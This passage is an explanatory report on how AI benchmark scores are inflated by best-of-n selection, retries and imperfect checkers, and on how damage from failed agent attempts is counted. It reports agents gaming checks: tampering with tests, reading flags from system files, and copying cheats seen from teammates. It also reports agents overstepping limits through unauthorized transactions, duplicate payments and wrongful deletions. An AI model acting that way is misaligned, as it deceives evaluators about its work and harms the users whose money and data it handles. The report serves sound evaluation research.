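Developers often combine selectors. All Hands AI, which makes coding agents, discarded proposed fixes that failed tests of whether existing features still worked and whether the reported bug was gone. A critic model then picked from the rest. On SWE-Bench-Verified, this raised the score from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, or 29 more of the 500 issues solved.

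### How a checker's errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets every answer wrong, and a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. The chance that the checker rejects 50 answers in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The model therefore gets credit for 64% of the tasks if it attempts each one 50 times.

Now suppose that 1% of the model's answers are right and the checker accepts all of them. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of accepted answers are right. More attempts don't change that share. The table is for a system that stops at the first accepted answer.

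| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted answer | Tasks where that answer is right | Tasks solved with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 78% | 26% | 39% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 33% | 87% |

The reported score, in the second column, is far too high. The true score is also lower than it would be with a perfect checker, because a wrong answer that passes the check ends the search before the model produces a right one.

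These figures assume that every task's checker is equally unreliable, which is the worst case for a given average. If the errors all occur on 5% of the tasks, where the checker accepts 40% of wrong answers, it still accepts 2% on average. But a model that is never right would then earn credit on only about 5% of the tasks after 50 attempts at each. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a checker's errors are spread across tasks as well as how many it makes. The same applies to the judges in jailbreak tests, whose verdicts also differ from one judge to another.

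### "Inference Scaling fLaws"

In a paper originally titled "Inference Scaling fLaws", Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by making many attempts and keeping a program that passed the tests. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (the 164 problems from the Codex study) and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the selected program was right. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

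The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs failed the hidden tests. This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. If 70% of a weak model's passing programs are right, then no matter how many attempts it gets, it can't beat a strong model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. Several of the models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

When Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the faulty programs, they found ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another could not handle an empty list. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

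They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong answers do damage. They gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong answer that passed the tests. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined this way, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

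If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, accepted answers have to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth having. If all tasks were alike, the share of accepted answers that are right would be the same on every attempt, so the best choice would be either no attempts or as many as possible. The best number falls in between because tasks differ. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a test's tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, again with a checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers. After one attempt per task, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. After 50 attempts, 29% are wrong, because nearly all the newly accepted answers come from the hard half.

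The models and both benchmarks are long out of date. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose checker accepts some wrong answers, but the low optimal number of attempts depends on the model and the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong answers accumulated much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, which made more attempts worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. The gain that All Hands AI later got from five attempts also shows that an imperfect selector can be useful. A newer problem is that agents can deliberately get past a checker.

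### Why selection favors cheating

*Reward hacking* means getting a task marked as complete without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the tests. A selector that keeps whatever passes will choose a successful cheat over an honest failure. If an agent solves a hard task honestly in 1% of runs and cheats its way past the tests in another 8%, eight out of nine passing runs are cheats. On an easy task that the agent solves honestly in 90% of runs and cheats on in 8%, only about a twelfth of the passing runs are cheats. Selection therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where developers have the most reason to use it.

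The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

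The last column of the table gives the highest possible chance that a model cheats at least once in ten runs, which it would reach if it cheated at the same rate in every scenario.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | up to 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | up to 10% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | up to 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | up to 87% |
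| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | up to almost 100% |

A rate of 8% may look tolerable for single runs, but when someone takes the best of ten, those ten could include a cheat more often than not. The rates don't show how often a selector would pick one, though. Gray Swan also counts behavior that may not help the agent pass, such as crossing a boundary it should respect, and the rates may differ on other tasks.

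*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating were excluded, so 37.1% of all passes were cheats. Some agents found published solutions online, while others read the flag from the test system's files. Prompts that forbade cheating reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% at best, and four models cheated more when given such prompts.

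To correct a score, an evaluator has to find the runs that involved cheating and decide how to count them. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on both steps. Detection is also incomplete, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which uses a language model to search run records for cheating, treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case its tool found, but warns that the tool could have missed others.

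Parallel attempts are riskier still if the agents can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to see, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Attempts by agents that share their work are therefore not independent, because one agent's cheat can lead others to cheat.

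### The best of ten runs

The 58% figure at the start of this section comes from the spread of scores between runs. With a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of ten runs scores x or less only if all ten do, which has probability F(x)¹⁰, where F(x) is the chance that a single run scores x or less. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected highest of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. The chance that at least one of the ten runs reaches 60% is 25%.

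| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score on 100 tasks | Expected best score on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2% | 55.0% |

The first few extra runs inflate the score the most. On 100 tasks, reporting the best of ten runs instead of a single run adds almost 8 points, and going from ten runs to fifty adds less than 4 more.

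The inflation is smaller if tasks vary in difficulty, because a task the model always or never solves adds no noise. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best of ten runs on 100 tasks is expected to score 56.3%. Judging by the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-Bench-Verified, the best of their ten runs was probably about 1 to 3 points above the average.

A maximum is harder to interpret when the runs use different prompts, agent setups or versions of a model, because some of these really are better. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds noise with the same standard deviation. The best observed score is expected to be about 11 points above the mean, but the true score of that version is expected to be only about 5.5 points above it. Choosing that version is sensible, but its winning score overstates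 how good it is. Running it again and reporting only the new result corrects this. New tasks are better than a repeat of the old ones, since a prompt may have won because it happened to suit the old tasks.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a dispute broke out over this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks models by user votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

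Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images.

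The paper's simulation showed that the best score rises with the number of versions, and that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one that enters only once. But the paper gives two different sizes for the effect, about 100 points for 10 versions in its summary and about 50 points for 20 in its main text.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the organizers. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

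LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. In its own simulation with identical models, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test privately if there was capacity. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, its team added that helping developers find the best version of their model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

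LMArena's figure for luck is plausible. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models should be about 14 points too high. The two identical entries had wider intervals, roughly 21 points either way. With errors of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points. Luck can therefore move a model past several close rivals but can't explain a gain of 100 points.

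A larger gain would have to come from real differences between versions. Such a gain is fair if the company releases the winning version and its competitors had the same chance to choose among versions. Meta did not meet the first condition with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said the tested model had been customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard separately. On the second condition, Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, even though the policy was formally open to all.

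*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended limiting how many versions a company can test privately, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score permanently. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires neither, so developers may still test multiple versions, receive the results privately and withdraw versions. If a company releases a model after private testing, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. These votes dilute the earlier ones, which largely corrects the inflation caused by picking the highest-scoring version. But readers still can't see how many versions the company tried, and companies that can afford to try more still have an advantage.

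### When the selector belongs in the score

Selection is legitimate when the selector is part of the system that people will use. If a company sells a coding agent that makes five attempts, runs the customer's tests and returns the version that does best on them, it should publish the score for that whole process. The selector can use only the information it will have in practice, which rules out the benchmark's hidden tests. The reported cost has to cover all five attempts, and the score should be reported as the product's, since a customer who buys access to the model alone will get the single-attempt result.

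The same condition applies to the choice of setup. A developer can report how well the prompt and tools that did best in development work, as long as customers get the same ones and the reported runs are new. But nobody can deploy the best of ten past runs, so a customer's next run will be an average one.

### Reading a headline score

Three announcements show how much can depend on the details below a headline figure.

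| System and benchmark | Headline | Comparison | What the headline adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hands AI's agent, SWE-Bench-Verified | 66.4% | 60.6% | Five attempts, with tests and a critic model as selectors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 91.9% | 88.8% | Several agents instead of one |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | A different agent setup |

Only All Hands AI's result is clearly best-of-n selection. The company reports the number of attempts, the selectors and the single-attempt score, which together show that selection added 5.8 points. Larger developers also use the method. Wilson (2026), in *What I learned from cheating clankers*, lists Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of parallel selection in coding.

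The second row is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes its ultra mode as using "subagents to accelerate complex work". The subagents might produce competing solutions from which a selector picks one, or each might do part of the job. If they divide the job, the whole run is a single attempt and best-of-n arithmetic doesn't apply. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) at least labels the result "multi-agent" and shows the ordinary mode next to it. The two modes differ by 3.1 points, which is less than the 6-point difference Anthropic found between the setups with the most and least computing resources on an earlier version of this benchmark.

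In the same chart, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 depends on who tested Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. OpenAI reported 84.3% for Mythos 5, while Anthropic reported 88.0% using its own setup, so the lead is either 4.5 or 0.8 points.

In the third case, the model is the same and the setup makes almost all the difference. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with an adapter for OpenAI's system and 62.7% with its standard setup. The 37-point gap is far too large to be luck. An earlier OpenAI post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once the setup let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The higher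 score is more useful to someone who will use those settings, but the lower one is better for comparisons with models tested in the standard setup.

A footnote's wording usually shows how a score was calculated. "Averaged over ten runs" means that the developer reduced the noise without raising the expected score, whereas reporting the "best of ten runs" raises it. "Pass@10" assumes a perfect selector, while "maj@10" or "cons@10" means a vote among ten answers. "Parallel test-time compute" often means that a selector was involved, and interpreting the score then requires the number of attempts, the information the selector had and the single-attempt score. If the footnote gives only the selected score, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the model rather than from the selection.

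## Counting retries in tests of AI agents

Agents rarely get through a long task without something going wrong. On Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks built by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 11 tool calls per run, and about two of them returned errors. It would be odd to count repeating a failed call as a second attempt at the task, although the agent has in a sense tried twice. It is less obvious how to count attempts when an agent submits a new answer after a checker rejects the first, or starts over with notes on what went wrong.

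An attempt is one complete try from a stated starting point to a scored result, and this definition is enough to decide how to count most retries. Anything an agent repeats between those two points is part of the same attempt. A new attempt begins when the agent returns to the starting point or receives a second scored result, and it should count toward k.

### Six kinds of retry

| Kind of retry | What the score measures | Signs in the logs |
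|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed tool call | One attempt, including recovery from errors | The same call twice in a run, with an error in between |
| Revising after test feedback | One attempt by the model together with its tests | Edits alternating with test runs before a single submission |
| Submitting several answers to the checker | Success within that number of submissions | Several calls to the checker in one run |
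| Restarting with notes | Success within a series of linked attempts | Text or files from an earlier run at the start of a new one |
| Restarting clean | pass@k, if any success counts | Several fresh environments for the same task |
| Rerunning after an infrastructure fault | One attempt, if the agent did not cause the fault | An aborted run, then another with the same task and settings |

**Failed tool calls.** The software around an agent can repeat failed calls automatically, but this may not change the score much. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) added up to two automatic retries, after waits of one and two seconds. When the version-control tool Git failed temporarily, coding agents completed 53 of 102 tasks without the automatic retries and 52 with them. When the sandbox they worked in failed temporarily, they completed 49 and 46. In the sandbox test, the agents had already recovered in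 all 102 runs without help. (The confidence intervals still allow for a change of more than ten points in either direction.)

The software may also repeat a request to the model. Li and colleagues allow up to five retries when the server returns a temporary error. These retries are harmless if only the connection failed. But if the software repeats a request because the model's answer was malformed, it gives the model a second chance that other models may not get.

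**Test feedback.** Hamdi and colleagues measured how much revision helps models write engineering code. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code instead of writing each program in one go, its pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and its pass^3 (all three succeed) rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. Revision therefore improved consistency more than it expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

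The agents wrote their own tests, which were often poor. In 28.5% of the 249 failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues analyzed, the tests contained the same error as the program. If an agent could instead revise its program using the tests that determine its score, each test run would amount to another submission. A report therefore needs to state whether the feedback came from the agent's own tests or from the scoring tests.

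An agent that submits five independent answers, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Rejections can also help it improve its next answer. The resulting score is comparable to pass@5, not pass@1.

Progress reports for long runs often obscure the effect of retries. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports the best score so far at each point in a 12-hour run, so the curve never falls, even if the agent later ruins its work. This is best-of-n selection, with the checker's scores determining which version counts. A user without that checker would get the agent's last version, or whichever one the agent chose. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) avoids the problem by having a separate judge model read the results of several rounds and pick one to submit. This produces one scored result, and the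 judge is part of the system under test.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, and after a failure it restarts with notes on what went wrong. If good notes raise the success rate of the second attempt to 50%, the agent succeeds within two attempts 65% of the time, compared with 51% for two attempts without notes. But if the notes contain a wrong diagnosis and lower the second rate to 10%, it succeeds within two attempts only 37% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate after each attempt.

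A sudden drop in the size of requests to the model can help locate the start of a new session. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, requests grew throughout every single-session attempt because each request included the conversation so far. They shrank when the software started a new session, but also when it condensed the history, so a drop doesn't prove that a restart occurred.

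**Clean restarts.** *ThunderSync* (2026) gives the agent three attempts at each task and resets both the environment and the agent's history each time, so later attempts receive no solutions or feedback from earlier ones. The usual formulas for repeated sampling therefore apply.

An agent's score can be misleading if test software restarts tasks from scratch without anyone knowing. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes software that silently reran a whole task up to five times after any error and kept only the last run. If an agent succeeds in 50% of runs, gives a wrong result in 30% and crashes in 20%, this software would report a success rate of 62%. Khurdi turned the feature off and added a check that the number of saved runs matches the number planned.

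### Reruns after infrastructure faults

A rerun is fair when a server fails through no fault of the agent, but it is hard to decide which failures qualify. The table compares the rules of *ThunderSync* and Thinkingbox with those of three other benchmarks. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write tools that find bugs in code. In *InfraBench* (2026), they manage computer networks and servers, and in *HippoCamp* (2026), they work with the files on a personal computer.

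| Test | What allows a rerun | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| *ThunderSync* | Infrastructure faults | Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets |
| *CheckerBench* | Infrastructure faults, at most twice | Refusals and errors in the agent's code |
| *InfraBench* | Faults before the agent starts work | Timeouts, crashes and damage by the agent |
| *HippoCamp* | Unreadable or empty answers, tool failures, hard timeouts | Complete but wrong answers |
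| Thinkingbox | No rerun for a failed trial | All errors, including those of the server |

*HippoCamp*'s rule is the most generous because it allows reruns when an agent runs out of time or returns an empty answer. The agent has usually failed in these cases, so rerunning it inflates the score, as in the example above. Thinkingbox's rule is the harshest, because it makes a model with an unreliable server look worse than it is. *InfraBench* has the best safeguard, since an agent there can't get another try by breaking its own environment. Even a fault that looks technical can be caused by the agent. For example, *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* reruns scripts that the system killed for using too much memory, but a script may use too much memory because the agent wrote it badly.

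Testers can also leave faulty runs unscored and report how many there were. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this for 11 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments. The missing runs could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point.

Evaluators should set their rule for reruns before they see any results, because they may be tempted to look harder for faults in failed runs than in successful ones. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) states its rerun policy in advance and applies it equally to both systems it compares.

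### Counting attempts and interactions separately

The number of attempts doesn't show how much an agent can do in each one. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. They estimate it by running each task repeatedly with limit T and applying the unbiased pass@k formula to the results. With T = 0, the agent can't use any tools and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

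More attempts can't always replace more interaction within each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to look up the director and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt will fail however often it tries, unless it already knows part of the answer or guesses it.

Zhai and colleagues used the measure to test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, teaches an agent to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model: the original, one trained to imitate 200 expert solutions, and one trained with reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. Each version answered 100 math problems without tools, 100 questions that needed two separate searches, and 100 that needed two chained searches. Each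 question was run 64 times at each limit.

On the chained questions, the original model and the version trained with reinforcement learning gained little from more than two rounds of interaction, which is consistent with the questions needing two searches. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend allowing two rounds on such questions before using the rest of the budget for more attempts.

With T = 5, the original scored slightly higher than the reinforcement-learning version on a single attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The reinforcement-learning version overtook it at around four attempts. With 64 attempts, the reinforcement-learning version solved 81 questions, the original 77 and the imitation version 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

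The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The reinforcement-learning version solved five questions that the original never solved, and the reverse happened once. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either version, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On the math problems, where the training made no overall difference, each version solved three that the other did not. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt also has a 53% chance of failing it 64 times in a row. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because reinforcement learning solved nine chained questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

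### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator or user with a fixed time budget B can use it for one long run or divide it among several short ones. If F(t) is the probability that a run succeeds within time t, the long run succeeds with probability F(B). Splitting the budget into m equal runs gives a success probability of 1 − (1 − F(B/m))ᵐ, provided that a checker can recognize a success.

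If an agent succeeds within one hour 30% of the time and within two hours 40% of the time, two one-hour runs are better than one two-hour run, because at least one of them succeeds 51% of the time. If the agent starts more slowly and succeeds within one hour only 5% of the time, two one-hour runs reach only about 10%, and one two-hour run, still at 40%, is much better. In general, splitting a two-hour run in two helps when the agent is more likely to succeed in the first hour of a new run than in the second hour of a run that hasn't yet succeeded.

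*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared longer runs with repeated runs on a machine-learning task. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two independent six-hour agents used the same twelve agent-hours in total, and the better of the two averaged 57.6. Taking the better of two runs therefore added 5.6 points, far more than the 0.7 gained by running one agent for another six hours. If scores follow a bell curve, a 5.6-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs.

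However, the six-hour scores came from the first half of twelve-hour runs, and an agent with a real six-hour limit might have worked differently. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that program robots, found that agents submitted earlier and more often when they knew they had only 20 minutes. In that study, whether splitting a fixed budget helped depended on how long the model took to reach its first success.

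Long coding sessions seem to improve faster than independent sampling at first but fall behind as they grow longer. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study that found this in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several shorter sessions could therefore do better than one long session with the same total number of tokens.

Comparisons of this kind should include cost. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued that without cost controls, researchers would build extremely expensive agents just to top leaderboards. They introduced three simple baseline agents, one of which only retries. A more complex agent is an improvement only if it outperforms simple retries on the same budget.

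More recent results allow the same comparison in dollars. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had eleven models fill in 45 audit worksheets eight times each. GPT-6 Astra could spend its budget in several ways:

| Use of GPT-6 Astra | Cost per worksheet | Worksheets with a success |
|---|---|---|
| One run, medium reasoning effort | $2.96 | 44% |
| Three runs, medium reasoning effort | $8.88 | 65% |
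| One run, maximum reasoning effort | $8.27 | 71% |

Here a single, more thorough run beats three ordinary ones, even though the 65% for three runs assumes that someone can always pick out the correct worksheet. Cheap models can still make retries attractive. Eight runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $1.12, and at least one of the eight succeeds on 60% of the worksheets. But an auditor would have to find the correct one, and the auditor's time would probably cost more than the runs.

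Budgets in hours, tokens and dollars can favor different methods. Parallel runs look efficient in hours because they do more work in the same time. *SEAR* points out that each restart gets its own allowance of submissions, so a fair comparison also has to limit total submissions.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

Since Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, other agent benchmarks have used it alongside pass@k. Models can rank very differently on the two measures. Thinkingbox, with 18 models and 20 runs per task, is the largest of the three examples here.

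| Model on Thinkingbox | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

Opus 5 ranks first for single attempts and for consistency but ninth on pass@20, where Kimi-K3 leads. Qwen3.8-27B, a far smaller model than Kimi-K3, also beats Opus 5 on pass@20, by ten points.

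The last column is a strict count, without the partial credit that raises Kimi-K3's published pass^20 to 17.6%. The published figure for Opus 5, 47.5%, matches the strict count, which suggests that Li and colleagues mixed two methods. The five models rank in the same order under the strict count and the published figures.

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads on every measure, with a pass@1 of 69%, a pass@8 of 87% and a pass^8 of 44%. The other models' ranks depend more on the measure. GPT-6 Astra is third on pass@8, with 76%, but ties for seventh on pass^8, with 13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is last on pass@8, with 44%, but ties for third on pass^8, with 18%. The benchmark has only 45 worksheets, so the gap between 13% and 18% is two worksheets.

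Astra was among the most consistent models on Thinkingbox but erratic on audit worksheets, even though both tests used medium reasoning effort. A model's consistency in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its consistency in another.

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts per task. In the 25 tasks that involve a conversation with a bank employee, each measure has a different winner:

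| Model on Bank-World | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |

The models' average success rates are too close to rank them with any confidence. The counts show a much clearer difference, which is that Grok can occasionally complete almost any of the tasks, while Sol completes a few reliably.

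### When a failed attempt can't be undone

When a test resets the environment after every attempt, failures have no lasting effects. In real use, a payment stays sent and several wrong passwords may lock an account, so the next attempt starts in a worse position than the first. Lockouts also limit how many attempts an attacker gets, which matters when estimating that number for cyber misuse tests.

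An agent may not know whether an action failed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the system returned an error. In one run, the agent checked the payment history, found the payment and moved on. In another, it paid the same person again. Both runs passed all eleven checks, because the checks covered only who had received money and whether each payment was for $200.

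If an agent gets an error while making a payment, a blind retry fixes the problem if the error came before the payment went through, but the user is charged twice if it came afterwards. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives agents sensible rules for this. An agent should check whether the earlier action took effect before repeating it, and refer the matter to a person if it can't find out. A quick check may miss an action that succeeded, since one of the simulated platforms takes up to three minutes to show a new post.

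Software can also prevent duplicates with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol's interface for agents accepts requests without a key, so a retry could repeat both the order and the payment.

Preventing an agent from repeating an action does not tell it whether the action succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), simpler designs repeated an action in 33 of 50 trials after a lost or delayed response, while the full design never did. The study then tested crashes with a version that blocked duplicates but did not check the outcome afterwards. In 100 trials, this version made no duplicates but never established whether the action had succeeded. The full design established this every time.

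Attempts to recover can also cause new damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) found wrong changes and deletions that a search for duplicates would miss, and recommends comparing the final state with what the task required. Thinkingbox already makes this comparison, and 43% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analyzed contained a change that should not have been there.

How a model fails therefore affects whether it is safe to let it try again. On nine Bank-World tasks, Rupawalla checked the attempts in which agents carried out transactions that needed approval. Gemini acted without approval or with the wrong amount in 17 of 64 attempts, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Grok did so in none of 67, even though it never passed a conversational task all eight times. On another task, however, Grok charged a customer the same fees twice in all eight attempts.

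### Charging for failed attempts

The simplest way to account for damage is to report it separately from success. Khurdi compares the full database before and after each run and counts any unauthorized change that can't properly be undone as damage. He reports *safe^k*, the probability that k runs all avoid damage, alongside pass^k. Both are necessary because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect safe^k.

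The two measures can diverge sharply. One task asks the agent to reopen an incident report and to advance a change that lacks the required approval. The correct response is to do the first part and stop. According to the benchmark's original checker, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in all 32 runs, but four of those runs made unauthorized changes. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in five of 32 runs. At that rate, five attempts would cause damage at least once 57% of the time. (Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so these rates don't apply to everyday work.)

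A test can also combine success and damage in one score by ending a series of attempts at the first success or the first damage. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds cleanly, d the probability that it causes damage, and f the probability that it fails harmlessly, so that the three add up to 1. Then:

success before damage within k attempts = s × (1 − fᵏ) / (1 − f)

The table uses s = 30%, d = 10% and f = 60%.

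| Attempts allowed | Success if every failure is erased | Success before damage | Damage before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99% | 75% | 25% |

Ordinary pass@k approaches 100% as attempts increase, but the probability of success before any damage can't exceed s/(s + d), or 75%. If the harm from damage is more than three times the benefit of a success, even the first attempt isn't worth making, and more attempts increase the expected loss. The calculation assumes that someone notices the damage and stops, but the double payment shows that this is not guaranteed. It also ignores that the tasks left after several failures are harder, so later attempts are less likely to succeed, often with a similar risk of damage.

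When failures change the starting conditions in complicated ways, it is more realistic not to reset the environment between attempts. The evaluator lets the agent make its k attempts one after another and checks only the final state. A locked account then blocks later attempts, and a duplicate payment remains in the final state. The attempts are no longer independent, so the result is not a pass@k score, but it is closer to what a user would experience.

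## Testing for dangerous capabilities when an attacker can try again

An attacker who asks a model for a way into someone else's computer often loses almost nothing if the answer fails, and can ask again. *Dangerous-capability tests*, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, therefore need an attempt rule that fits the attacker. Evaluators base this rule on a *threat model*, a statement of who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and with what resources.

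The scoring rule also depends on the claim. To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an evaluator has to give it every reasonable chance, with many attempts, good tools and credit for any success, because even one success in a hundred runs disproves the claim. That one success is little evidence that the model can do harm reliably. To show reliability, the evaluator needs the average success rate or pass^k.

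Refusals should not count as failures in a test of ability, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to help. Evaluators therefore often test versions without the usual safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both the production version of OpenAI's model and an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version for some of the biological tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, but that version still occasionally refused. Each refusal uses up an attempt and makes the model look less capable.

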